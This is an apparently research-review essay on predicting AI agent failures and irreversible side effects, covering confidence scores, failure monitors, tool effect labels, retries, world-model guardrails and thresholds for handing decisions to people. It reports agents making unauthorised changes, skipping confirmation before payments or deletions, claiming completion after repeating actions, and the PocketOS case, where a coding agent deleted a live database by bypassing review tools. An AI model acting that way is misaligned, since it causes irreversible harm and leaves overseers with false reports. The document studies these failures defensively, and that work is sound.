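No score worked everywhere. On airline tasks, counting turns ranked runs better for every model than self-assessment did. There were only 50 of these tasks, and most models had 10 to 13 runs in the smaller of the two groups, so the exact figures are uncertain. How weak token probabilities were also depended on how the step scores were combined. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom tasks, the probability of the whole action had an AUROC of 0.73 when averaged over the run and 0.23 when taken from the first step alone.

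As with SQL queries, runs can agree because they fail in the same way. A separate model compared pairs of runs on τ²-bench and judged that they reached the same outcome in 95% of pairs where both runs succeeded, 40% where both failed, and 22% where only one succeeded.

All of these scores are available only after the run has finished. Agreement also requires complete extra runs, so an agent that changes data can measure it only in a copy of the system. One version avoids the extra runs by keeping the conversation fixed and sampling five next actions without carrying any of them out. In the study's test of this version with GPT-4o-mini on airline tasks, the best AUROC was 0.59. The shop's agent could safely do the same before its UPDATE, but this result suggests it would learn little about whether its task will fail.

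### Why the last step helps more in some tasks

Final confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85 in web research but only 0.51 to 0.58 in Kaddour and colleagues' ordinary reviews of code. Li and colleagues also tested three of their models on TerminalBench, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, and the results show that this gap isn't a general difference between research and coding.

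| Model | Research, halfway | Research, end | TerminalBench, halfway | TerminalBench, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 0.594 | 0.852 | 0.717 | 0.789 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.585 | 0.851 | 0.781 | 0.866 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.583 | 0.855 | 0.655 | 0.851 |

On TerminalBench, stated confidence was informative at the end of a run and already fairly informative halfway through. Li and colleagues suggest that commands change files, which makes it harder for the agent to start again on another path, so its early confidence is more likely to be about the path it ends up taking. If this is right, agents should switch paths less often on TerminalBench. Li and colleagues tested this and found switches in 50% of TerminalBench runs, compared with 87% on BrowseComp. The tasks also differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that lasting changes are the cause.

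Kaddour and colleagues suggest that the final reviews are poor because a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. In one example, the reviewer gave a task a 45% chance of success before the work began, because it depended on a setting name that was hard to find. After seeing a tidy patch, the reviewer raised this to 82%, but the patch failed. They didn't test this explanation directly. The bug search offers some indirect support, since it should counteract the distraction and did raise the AUROC for Claude and Gemini, though not for GPT-5.2-Codex.

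In a 25-task test of whether models favour their own work, GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own patches higher estimates of success than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT-5.2-Codex's patches above its own. Both models were overconfident about both sets of patches, so favouritism can't be the main cause of the overconfidence.

Two further explanations seem likely to me to be worth testing, though neither study did so.

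A research agent can check its answer against the question, whereas a code reviewer can't see the tests that will decide whether a patch passes. Once the research agent has found Francis Bartels, for example, it can look up whether he was a headmaster, taught a Nobel laureate and became an ambassador. A second difference is that the TerminalBench agents saw the results of their own commands, while Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers couldn't run anything. Repeating the reviews with permission to run code would show how much the second difference matters.

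### Learning the signs of failure from past runs

An outside observer can sometimes predict an agent's failure earlier than the agent can. Li and colleagues had a second model, GLM-5.1, monitor GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs for signs such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through a run, GLM-5.1 had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for GLM-4.7's own confidence. At the end, GLM-4.7's confidence was the better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.93 compared with 0.81.

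Some monitors learn these signs from earlier runs whose outcomes are known. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) trains small classifiers on a model's hidden states. Their AUROC was 0.86 after the first round for Qwen2.5-7B in the text game TextCraft. For Qwen3-1.7B in the simulated shop WebShop, it rose from 0.59 in the first round to 0.90 in the third. These are small models on fairly simple tasks, and the method needs access to the model's internals.

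*StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that needs only the text of a run. It consists of small language models trained on past attempts at 4,867 coding tasks. At the fifth step and every three steps after that, it reads the agent's last three actions and their results and estimates the chance that the run will fail. At the first check, its AUROC was about 0.64 for runs by GPT-5.6 Luna, compared with 0.45 to 0.49 for the same small models without this training.

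Liang and colleagues used earlier successful runs to set the stopping threshold, aiming to stop no more than 5% of them. They then used the same threshold on two benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Failing runs stopped | Successful runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 6 of 119 | 3 of 306 |
| SWE-bench Pro, Python tasks | 30 of 69 | 40 of 144 |

On SWE-bench Pro, the monitor stopped more runs that would have succeeded than runs that would have failed, although it ranked runs almost as well overall as it did on SWE-bench Verified. One likely reason is that successful runs were longer on SWE-bench Pro, which gave them more chances to cross the threshold. The monitor still cut the cost of each solved task by 24%, because it reduced spending on long runs. That may suit a company paying for computing time, but a person who had to review every stopped run would find that most would have succeeded.

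#### Does a monitor work on a new agent?

Operators change models often, so a monitor will soon be used on agents it wasn't trained on. In *EarlyEval*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained two classifiers on runs by many agents, one to predict success and one to predict failure. They tested the classifiers on each agent after training them only on the others. On SWE-bench Verified, the system stopped about 35% of the held-out agent's runs early and correctly predicted the outcomes of 95% of those it stopped.

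However, the classifiers had seen other agents attempt the same 500 tasks, and the shop couldn't expect to have such attempts for a new request. Changing the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, also hurt the predictions more than changing the model did. On TerminalBench, 83% of the success predictions were right for an unseen model at the recommended setting, compared with 69% for an unseen scaffold.

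An average can hide much worse predictions for a particular agent. In *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, Cao (2026) looked for such cases with a similar predictor and ten models on SWE-bench Verified. The predictor stopped a run only when its confidence in the outcome was at least 95%. Its success predictions were right 95% of the time, close to its average confidence of 97%, but its failure predictions were right only 85% of the time. Nearly half of the mistaken failure predictions were for one model whose test runs were all marked successful.

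When Cao used one predictor for two unseen agents, their calibration gaps typically differed by only about 2 percentage points for success predictions and 4 for failure predictions, after allowing for the agents' different success rates. But the predictor was about 14 points too confident that GPT-5-mini would succeed and about 11 points too confident that Claude Opus 4.6 would fail. Both errors persisted when Cao changed the training agents, the tasks and the threshold.

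Cao couldn't confirm either error on TerminalBench. The predictor's confidence never got high enough to predict a success for GPT-5-mini, and the result for Claude Opus 4.6 was too uncertain to interpret. So it is unclear whether these errors occur with these models generally or only in their runs on one benchmark. An operator who switches to a new agent should check the monitor on some of that agent's own runs before trusting a 95% threshold.

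### What can wait until the last step

In search tasks, waiting until the end to act on low confidence works well. Li and colleagues tested two ways of using low confidence, with two models on all three research benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues' method makes the agent pause and reconsider during the run. The other method lets the agent finish and, if its final confidence is below 90%, restarts the task with a note that the previous answer was probably wrong. Restarting gave more correct answers in every comparison, for a similar number of steps.

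Starting again is safe here because searching and reading pages change nothing. A failed attempt wastes time and money, but the user never has to see the wrong answer.

The shop can't use its agent this way because reopening the wrongly closed accounts would change their status again, and the trigger would send those customers a second message. If a task has an irreversible step in the middle, the decision has to come before that step, when confidence in the whole task is often barely more accurate than a guess.

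## Can an agent predict what its action will change?

Before an irreversible step, an agent can try to predict what the step will change, which is a narrower question than whether the whole task will succeed. Let W(a, t) be the state of the world at time t if the agent takes action a, and W(nothing, t) the state at the same time if the agent does nothing. The action's effect is every difference between the two.

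An action's effect is the difference between what happens with the action and what would happen without it, not the difference between before and after. If a customer places an order while the shop's UPDATE is running, the database changes, but the agent didn't cause that. The customers who never ordered aren't part of the effect, because their accounts stay open whether or not the agent acts, so one can find them only by comparing the effect with the request.

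An intended effect is one that the request asked for, such as the closed accounts. A side effect is any other change, such as the e-mails. Either kind can be delayed. If a returning customer can't log in next month, that is an intended effect of closing accounts. A customer taking offence at the e-mail and moving to a competitor is a side effect, and it may take weeks to appear. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) describes a code agent that changes the structure of a database. The command is valid and matches the request, but it also removes a rule that keeps linked tables consistent. Other services depend on that rule, so the harm appears one or two steps later.

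### How benchmarks find unwanted changes

Effects are easy to measure in a simulated world, where nothing changes unless the agent changes it. The benchmark AppWorld has agents write code that operates nine simulated applications. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, describe its tests as checks on the final database state that also catch unintended changes. *SWE-Shift* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, summarises the same tests as a comparison with "expected and allowed" differences. In outline, a check of this kind works as follows:

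1. Save the databases before the agent starts.
2. When it has finished, list every record that it added, changed or removed.
3. Fail the run if an expected difference is missing.
4. Fail it too if the list contains a difference that the task neither requires nor allows.

For the account job, the expected differences would be the accounts that should now be closed, and an allowed difference might be a new log entry. As with τ²-bench, the check would miss the e-mails unless it also covered a simulated mailbox. The shop can't use the method directly because its customers and staff change the same tables while the agent works, so a before-and-after comparison would mix their changes with the agent's.

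Agents make unwanted changes fairly often when researchers test for them. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) examines 337 runs in which agents made 421 changes that nobody had authorised. The most common included replies to e-mails, comments on support tickets, and new or cancelled calendar events. In half of the runs, people outside the organisation could see the result. Many models treated permission for one limited change as permission to update linked records or notify more people. Ambiguous requests made this worse, and stronger models did not necessarily ask more questions.

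An agent can make a requested change incorrectly. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) sorts failed runs in simulated business workflows by their main symptom. On average across models, in 10.3% of failures the agent had successfully changed something but left it in the wrong state. For o3-pro, the figure was 27.8%. Another 2.9% of failures came from omitting a required change. Most of the other failures were cruder, such as continuing after a tool had returned an error.

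### Effects that the tool declares

An agent could know an action's effect in advance if the tool's builder has described the effect. Kovalenko and Redchych built EffectWorld, a simulated office and shop in which every tool has one of four effect types.

| Type | What the tool does | Example | Rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Computes a result from its inputs alone | Turn "next Friday" into a date | Don't call it if the value is already known |
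| Read | Looks at data without changing it | Find an order | Don't repeat it unless something has changed |
| Write | Makes a change that someone can correct later | Add an item to a basket | Read the data first |
| Destructive | Makes a change that nobody can take back | Send an e-mail, pay, delete | Propose it and wait for the user to confirm |

Whether an action counts as write or destructive depends on its consequences, not on how it changes the database. Sending an e-mail only adds a message to a mailbox, but it counts as destructive because the recipients will have read it.

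Each tool's declarations also specify whether it is idempotent, meaning that calling it twice with the same inputs leaves the same state as calling it once. Cancelling an order is idempotent, while adding an item to a basket is not. Finally, the declarations list the records the tool reads and writes. With this information, a program can replay an agent's calls and detect an unconfirmed deletion, a repeated payment or a change to data the agent never read, without a person or another model judging the run.

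Kovalenko and Redchych used EffectWorld to train small open models. Before training, Qwen3-4B completed 53% of 498 office tasks and made 94 destructive calls without confirmation. After training, it completed 99% and almost never skipped a confirmation. On a harder set that included eight new kinds of office task, its success rate rose from 52% to about 81%.

The habit of asking first didn't carry over to the simulated shop, whose tools never appeared in training. The table shows results for 547 tasks there.

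| Version of Qwen3-4B | Shop tasks completed | Destructive calls without confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74.4% | 7 |
| Trained on office tasks | 82.6% | 24 |
| Same, with effect types written in the tool descriptions | 83.9% | 19 |
| Same as row two, with examples of declining when the right tool is missing | 77.9% | 42 |
| Same as row two, with examples of declining when similar tools don't fit | 73.9% | 64 |

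The trained model completed more tasks, but it was more than three times as likely to pay, cancel or refund without asking. Kovalenko and Redchych think this happened because the text the model saw didn't include the declarations, so it learned to ask before using tools with particular names. Writing the effect types into the descriptions helped only a little, and the drop from 24 to 19 could be chance. Three other small models showed the same pattern, although two of them had completed so few shop tasks before training that they had little chance to do damage then.

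These models are very small, and the models that run most agents today may generalise better. Operators don't have to rely on the model's behaviour, because software between the agent and its tools can check the declared type and block every destructive call until a person confirms it.

That protection depends on a correct declaration. *Atomix* (2026) describes a system that treats an agent's tool calls as transactions, and tests it with deliberately wrong declarations. With correct declarations, no irreversible effect got through in 200 trials. With the wrong effect type, 17 did, and when the declaration omitted the way to reverse an action, 35 did. Listing too few affected records caused 66 violations of other rules, while listing too many caused none, so it is safer to overstate a tool's effects than to understate them.

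The shop's agent probably has one general tool for running SQL, which can do anything from reading data to deleting it. Even a separate tool for changing an account's status would look like an ordinary write, since staff can change the status back. The change is destructive only because of the trigger, so whoever labelled the tool would have had to know about the trigger to label it correctly.

#### What real tools declare

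The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting models to tools. It lets a tool's provider label the tool as read-only, destructive, idempotent or "open-world" (interacting with outside systems). The labels are advisory, so a provider can omit them or get them wrong.

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, collected the labels of 98,291 tools from servers in the official MCP registry. Of these tools, 74% had at least one label, but a single publisher raised that figure by supplying 45% of the tools and labelling all of them. Among the other publishers' tools, 53% had at least one label.

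Providers had set the label for destructive actions to true or false for 66% of tools, but the label means nothing for a tool that is also marked read-only. Once those are excluded, only 12.9% of tools had a usable label, and just 3.1% were marked destructive. An agent that treated a missing label as a sign of safety would be trusting many tools whose providers had not said whether they were destructive.

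Four yes-or-no labels also leave out much of what an agent needs to know before acting, such as how to reverse an action, who will see it, and how to find out whether it happened.

### When the agent can't tell whether it has acted

The last of those omissions matters whenever a connection fails. Suppose an agent charges a customer's card and gets no reply. The payment may or may not have gone through, and sending it again risks charging the customer twice.

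In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine models on tasks involving six simulated services, including billing, e-mail and software deployment. Li told the models to perform every action exactly once and kept a hidden record of everything that took effect, which showed when an agent had repeated an action. The table gives the results for the six strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

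| What happened to the request | What the agent saw | Runs with a repeated action |
|---|---|---|
| It took effect, but the reply got lost | No reply | 0.5% |
| It took effect, but the service reported a failure | An error | 8% |
| It was still on its way and took effect 90 seconds later | No reply | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | Success | 74% |

When only the reply was missing, the models checked whether the payment was there before trying again, as a careful person would. This check failed when the request was still on its way, because the agent found no payment and sent a second request, and then both arrived. Waiting did not help these agents either, since all 123 that waited at least a minute before trying again ended up repeating the action.

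Li proves that no amount of checking can solve this without a known limit on the delay. The proof compares a world in which the request is lost with one in which it arrives after the agent has stopped waiting. Until the request arrives, the agent sees the same thing in both worlds. To always finish the job in the first world, it must send the request again, which makes it act twice in the second. A confidence score doesn't help, since it would have to be the same in both worlds.

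Idempotency keys do work. An idempotency key is a unique label that the agent attaches to a request, and a service that receives two requests with the same key carries out only one. When Li let every action accept a key, the share of runs with a repeated action fell from 28% to 4%. Nearly all of the improvement came without special software, because the models used keys whenever they could. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) similarly describes keys as the stronger guarantee and checking before a retry as "best effort".

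Li also found that in 90% of the runs with a repeated action, the agent reported that it had completed the task. Agents repeated fewer actions when they had no way to check (13%) than when they could look the action up (28% or more). Agents that couldn't check usually asked a human operator, while those that could relied on a search that couldn't yet show the pending request.

The shop's UPDATE is idempotent for the table, since closing a closed account changes nothing. Whether it is idempotent for the customers depends on when the trigger fires. If it fires for every row the command touches, a second attempt will send everyone a second e-mail.

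### Trying the action first, or undoing it afterwards

The shop can do a dry run with a SELECT, a discarded transaction or a test copy, none of which relies on anyone's description of the effect. But each shows the data only as it was at the moment of the test. If a customer places an order between the dry run and the real UPDATE, the dry run's result will be out of date.

Outside a single database, an agent often has no transaction to discard. The usual substitute is compensation, a second action taken to cancel the first, such as refunding a payment. Trofimov and Novikov catalogue ways an agent's effects can go wrong where they reach other people's systems. Four of these show why cancelling an action may not be the same as never taking it.

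| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| Something remains after the cancellation | An agent cancels a trip, but the flight is non-refundable |
| Somebody has already reacted | A supplier acts on an offer that the agent later withdraws |
| The agent cancels something that may not have happened | It refunds a payment whose outcome it doesn't know |
| Other work relied on the cancelled action | Invitations name a meeting room that the agent then gives up |

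The supplier's reaction is the hardest to deal with, because it happens outside any system the agent controls. The only remedy is to keep others from seeing the offer until it is final. That isn't always possible, since a negotiating agent has to make an offer before learning the other side's answer.

Some tools offer a safer step before the agent commits to an action. In another of Trofimov and Novikov's examples, an agent with a budget of €1,500 books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, but together they exceed the budget, and the agent can cancel only the hotel. If the airline had offered a price quote or a reservation that expires, the agent could have added up the two prices before booking either.

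The shop could create such a step itself. The agent could write the list of accounts to a separate table, and the system could close them two days later unless someone objected. The trigger wouldn't send anything during those two days, because no account's status would have changed. Staff would still have to notice that the never-customers were missing and remember that closing the accounts would send e-mails.

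Separating reversible from irreversible steps can also save money. In *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026), a cheap model works ahead on its own as long as it only reads data, because the system can discard the result of a mistaken search. A stronger model reviews the work before any step that changes something. This is safe only if the system can tell the two kinds of step apart, so undeclared effects are a problem here too.

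### Forecasts from a model

If nobody has declared an action's effect and there is no safe way to try it, a model can still forecast the result. A "world model" predicts the next state from the current state and a proposed action. A guardrail that uses a world model can warn the agent or block the action if the forecast looks dangerous.

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four models in two settings. One had office-style digital tasks with limits on which tools, files and information the agent could use. The other had simulated household jobs with physical hazards. Each agent worked under three conditions: without forecasts, with forecasts it could request, and with a guardrail that checked its proposed actions and sent back any that looked unsafe. The same model usually served as both agent and forecaster.

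The table compares runs without forecasts to runs with the guardrail. The digital scores are out of 100, and a household run counts as a safe success only if the agent finished the job and passed every safety check.

| Model | Digital tasks: safety | Digital tasks: completion | Household: safe successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
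| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

On digital tasks, the guardrail made every model safer, though two completed noticeably less of their work. On household tasks, only Gemini benefited. With forecasts, the average digital task took 6.3 times as many tokens, and the average household task took 3.2 times as many.

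Letting agents choose whether to request a forecast helped little. It lowered the safety score on digital tasks for Qwen and GLM and raised it slightly for the other two models. Agents requested a forecast in only 25% to 47% of digital runs. After reading one, they usually changed their action, but seldom to a safer one.

#### Are the forecasts right?

Zhao and colleagues also had seven models forecast risks in recorded runs, up to six actions ahead. The forecasts were often accurate overall but missed many of the actions that broke a rule. This can easily happen when most actions are harmless. If five actions in 100 will cause harm, a forecaster that calls all of them safe is right 95% of the time. That accuracy would satisfy the rule "act if at least 95% sure", even though the forecaster misses all five harmful actions.

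The relevant measure is recall, the share of risky actions that the forecaster identifies. For several models, recall dropped sharply for actions beyond the next one, even where overall accuracy held up. These forecasts are therefore most likely to miss delayed effects, which are also the effects an agent is least likely to notice by itself.

#### Does the agent use them?

Corrupting a guardrail's forecasts can raise its safety score while reducing task completion. Zhao and colleagues tampered with the forecasts for Qwen on digital tasks. Replacing the forecasts' content with irrelevant text raised the safety score by 3.5 points compared with real forecasts, but lowered task completion by 10.5 points. Inverting the forecasts raised safety to 90.1, the highest of the three conditions, but cut completion to 13.7.

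This is probably because an agent that does less also breaks fewer rules. Similarly, when systems were scored on unanswerable database questions, one that never answered could beat one that tried. A rise in safety doesn't show that a guardrail has predicted anything, so an operator should compare the guardrail with one that blocks the same number of actions at random.

Accurate forecasts didn't solve the problem either. In another version, the guardrail ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and reported what happened. Safety was 84.7 and completion was 78.3, both slightly lower than with ordinary forecasts. The copy showed only the result of one action, but some violations came later in the run. In one recorded run, the agent took a forecast of zero risk as reassurance and went ahead without checking further.

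Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) had reported similar findings in January in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*. In their games, navigation and robot tasks, the world model was an exact clone of the environment, so its predictions were correct. Most of the models tested still did worse on average with access to it, except the GPT-5 family. Across these tasks and a set of visual questions, some agents used the simulator in fewer than 1% of cases, and agents misused its predictions in about 15%. Larger GPT models used it less often than smaller ones. Qian and colleagues conclude that agents mainly struggle to decide when to simulate and what to do with the result. The models they tested are now old, but Zhao and colleagues' results with much newer ones suggest that the difficulty remains.

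#### Deferring when every option looks unsafe

Madapathi avoids this weakness by taking the decision away from the language model. A simple planner handles it:

1. Simulate each available action three steps ahead.
2. Discard every action that leads to an unsafe state at any of those steps.
3. If any actions remain, choose the one that does most for the goal.
4. If none remain, defer.

The tests used artificial systems of 10 or 20 variables that influence one another, with a known rule for what counts as unsafe. In a quarter of the cases, all six available actions were unsafe, so deferring was the right choice. Madapathi scored each planner by

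excess violations = (v − v_best) ÷ (v_none − v_best),

where v is how often the planner broke the safety rule, v_best is the rate for a planner that simulated the true system, and v_none is the rate for one that assumed its actions would change nothing. If those two rates were 10% and 30%, a score of 0.25 would mean that the planner broke the rule 15% of the time.

The best forecasting model had learned which variables affect which others. It scored 0.25 on the smaller systems, against 0.31 for the best alternative, and 0.41 on the larger ones, against 0.53 (lower is better). The lead on the smaller systems was too small to be reliable, except when actions changed two variables at once, a case none of the models had seen in training. Madapathi earlier reported that the method cut violations by a factor of 36, but withdrew that claim after finding that the original model had learned no connections.

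The method worked only when the model's variables were the ones that the actions and the safety rule referred to. When it had to work out its own variables from the data, it did worse than the alternatives. This would be a serious problem at the shop, because a forecaster with variables for accounts and orders but none for outgoing mail could not represent the e-mails, however well it had learned everything else. No version performed nearly as well as the planner that knew the true system, even though the test systems were far simpler than a company's software.

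### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent had been working in a staging environment, a test version of the software separate from the one customers use. It tried to fix a problem with its login credentials by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data, but the volume belonged to the live database.

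*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account by Abdelwahab, explains how a single command could do this. The agent found an access token on the user's machine with permission for everything in the account, and used it to send a deletion request directly to Railway's programming interface. The same deletion on Railway's website could have been undone for 48 hours, but the older interface that the agent used deleted the volume at once and made the backups appear to be gone.

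Nobody has published confidence scores for this run, so we can only infer what each unit of confidence would probably have shown. Token probabilities would have been little use because the command was short and in a standard format. The execution result would have looked fine because Railway's system accepted and carried out the request. Confidence in the whole task might have been low, but that wouldn't have singled out this command.

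A verifier that compared the command with the request might have flagged the deletion, because nobody had asked for it. But an agent often has to take steps that the user never mentioned, and deleting an unused test volume could be one of them. This deletion was a disaster because of which system used the volume, so checking the command's effect on the world would have been the clearest way to catch it.

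Even then, asking the agent for a confidence estimate might not have been enough. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes the agent's later explanation that it had "guessed" the deletion would affect only staging and had not verified this. An explanation that a model produces when asked may not describe what actually led to the command. If this one is roughly accurate, though, the agent could have stated high confidence that only staging would be affected and been wrong. A read-only lookup of which environment the volume belonged to would have been far more informative.

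The other safeguards in this section would have helped only if they covered the route the agent took. Railway already had tools for agents and a way to review changes before they took effect, but the agent bypassed both by sending the request directly. A token limited to the staging environment would have stopped the deletion whatever the agent believed.

Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the interface that the agent used. It also restored the data from separate disaster backups, within 30 minutes of its chief executive speaking to PocketOS's founder, according to Leib. The deletion was therefore reversible by the usual definition, although neither the agent nor the founder knew that at the time. But restoring the data didn't undo the 30 hours of disruption the founder described, in which rental firms couldn't find the records of people who had come to collect their cars.

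## When should an agent act, and when should it hand the decision over?

An agent that is about to delete a live database, as at PocketOS, should need far more certainty than one that is about to run a search. A fixed rule such as "act if at least 95% sure" treats the two alike. An operator can work out a better threshold from four quantities:

- p, the probability that the action is right
- L, the loss if it is wrong
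- D, the cost of a review beforehand, including the delay
- r, the share of wrong actions that the review prevents

If the agent acts alone, the expected loss is (1 − p)L. A review costs D, and the mistakes it misses still cost (1 − r)(1 − p)L on average. Handing over is therefore better when

D + (1 − r)(1 − p)L < (1 − p)L, which simplifies to r(1 − p)L > D.

The agent should act alone only if p is at least 1 − D ÷ (rL). The table gives this threshold for a review that costs 5, in the same unit the operator uses for losses.

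| Action | Loss if wrong | Threshold if review prevents every error | Threshold if review prevents half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read some data | 10 | 0.5 | 0 (never hand over) |
| Change a record | 100 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Send a message to a customer | 1,000 | 0.995 | 0.99 |
| Delete a database | 10,000 | 0.9995 | 0.999 |

The 95% rule is right only when the loss from a mistake is 20 times the loss from a perfect review. An agent following it interrupts people needlessly over searches and makes far too many deletions without review. Even when the agent is 99% sure about a deletion, acting has an expected loss of 100, compared with 5 for a review.

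A poor reviewer lowers the threshold for acting without review, because a review that rarely catches mistakes uses the operator's resources and prevents few of them. The operator would do better to find another reviewer or drop the action.

This kind of rule is much older than language models. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gives the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may decline to classify. If a mistake carries a loss of 1 and declining carries a loss of c, the system should decline whenever its most likely answer has a probability of 1 − c or less. This is the threshold above with c = D ÷ L and a perfect review. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets c vary from case to case, which an agent needs if it both reads and deletes data. The TrustSQL threshold of c ÷ (c + 1) also fits the formula, with D = 1 for the point lost by abstaining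 and L = c + 1.

An agent doesn't need an exact probability to follow Chow's rule. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that if the threshold is 0.8, it makes no difference whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96. But an agent with several thresholds has to be accurate near each of them, and scores that cluster near the top of the scale are unlikely to separate 0.999 from 0.9999. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. An operator could similarly set a stricter threshold for each type of action where the agent tends to be overconfident.

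### Which probability belongs in the formula

The formula works only if p is the probability of avoiding the failure that costs L. Suppose the shop's agent is 97% sure that its UPDATE selects the right customers, and a wrong selection would cost 100. The expected loss is 3, which is less than the cost of a review, so the agent should act. Suppose there is also a 2% chance that the command has an unwanted side effect costing 10,000. That adds 200 to the expected loss, so the agent should clearly hand the decision over.

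When an action can fail in several ways, the agent should hand the decision over if Σ rₖqₖLₖ > D, where qₖ is the chance of failure k, Lₖ is the resulting loss and rₖ is the share of such failures that the review prevents. A colleague who only reads the SQL might catch most wrong selections but none of the e-mails, so rₖ would be zero for the e-mails, the more damaging failure. The shop would need a reviewer who checks the triggers.

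### How much evidence a strict threshold needs

A threshold of 0.9995 is easy to calculate and very hard to support with data. Suppose an operator examines n past actions that the agent rated above the threshold and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 0.05%, the chance of such a clean record would be 0.9995ⁿ. To rule out an error rate that high with 95% confidence, this chance has to be at most 5%, so

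n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9995 ≈ 5,990.

The operator therefore needs about 6,000 cases without an error. One error raises the requirement to about 9,500. By comparison, 59 error-free cases are enough to support an error rate below 5%.

At ten deletions a week, the shop would need more than eleven years to collect 6,000 cases, and it would probably change the agent's model many times before then. Benchmarks can't supply the missing cases because too many of their labels are wrong, as with Spider and BIRD.

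Researchers who study rare failures have the same problem. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that the number of labelled runs needed grows in inverse proportion to the failure rate, and that 2,000 runs per model typically contain no failure. By the calculation above, 2,000 clean runs support only the claim that the error rate is below about 0.15%. ALE reverses the effect of a model's fine-tuning so that the failure becomes common, measures the failure rate there, and uses it to estimate the original model's rate. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) concentrates its tests on the kinds of question that models tend to get wrong. Both methods save a lot of testing, but they need a test that detects the failure when it happens.

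It may be easier to lower L than to prove that p is high enough. If the shop delays each deletion by two days so that staff can cancel it, a mistake might cost 100 instead of 10,000. The threshold then falls from 0.9995 to 0.95, which the shop could support with 59 clean cases. If an operator can't reduce the loss from a mistaken action, it is sensible to review every action of that kind.

### Spending checks where mistakes cost most

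Operators usually have more than one kind of check available, and a limited budget for all of them. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, extend the threshold to this situation. For each tool call, CASEL estimates the chance that the call is wrong and how serious that would be, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then chooses the response with the lowest total of remaining expected harm and cost:

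total = γ × (chance of being wrong) × (consequence) + cost of the response.

Here γ is the share of errors that get past the check, so it corresponds to 1 − r. It is 1 for acting directly, 0.42 for verifying the call, 0.15 for trying it in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the system), and 0.04 for human approval. The table applies these values to three calls that each have a 20% chance of being wrong, counting only computing costs.

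| Call | Consequence | Act directly | Verify | Sandbox | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.05 | **0.010** | 0.024 | Not available | Not available |
| Reversible edit | 0.40 | 0.080 | 0.054 | **0.044** | Not available |
| Irreversible transfer | 0.90 | 0.180 | 0.096 | Not available | **0.051** |

A rule based only on the chance of being wrong would treat the three calls alike. CASEL instead lets the search go ahead, tries the edit in a sandbox and sends the transfer to a person. Each check has to suit how reversible the action is, so some checks are unavailable. For example, trying a transfer in a sandbox doesn't undo the real one.

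Zhang, Shen and colleagues compared several rules in a simulation with 6,000 runs of 20 actions each, repeated 20 times. They counted a run as harmful if at least one action failed with a consequence of 0.45 or more. Every rule in the table had the same computing budget except the version without checks.

| Rule for choosing what to check | Harmful runs | Actions sent to a person | Runs without any error |
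|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 32.76% | 0% | 29.5% |
| Chance of being wrong | 14.75% | 6.9% | 48.8% |
| Consequence | 4.38% | 13.8% | 43.5% |
| Chance multiplied by consequence | 5.82% | 12.6% | 46.3% |
| CASEL | 7.02% | 8.7% | 47.0% |
| CASEL with verification as its only check | 15.53% | 0% | 46.6% |

Taking consequences into account roughly halved the number of harmful runs. It also slightly lowered the share of error-free runs, because the system spent less effort on mistakes that hardly mattered.

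Simply multiplying chance by consequence prevented more harmful runs than CASEL's full calculation but required more human approvals. Over 1,000 runs, it would mean about 12 fewer harmful runs and 780 more approvals, or 65 more approvals for each harmful run avoided. Whether that is worthwhile depends on D and L.

The type of check mattered as much as the choice of what to check. When CASEL's only available check was verifying calls, it had slightly more harmful runs than the rule based on uncertainty alone, which could use every type of check. Adding a rule that gave each run a total risk budget raised the share of harmful runs to 11.82%, because runs that had used up their budget used checks on harmless actions.

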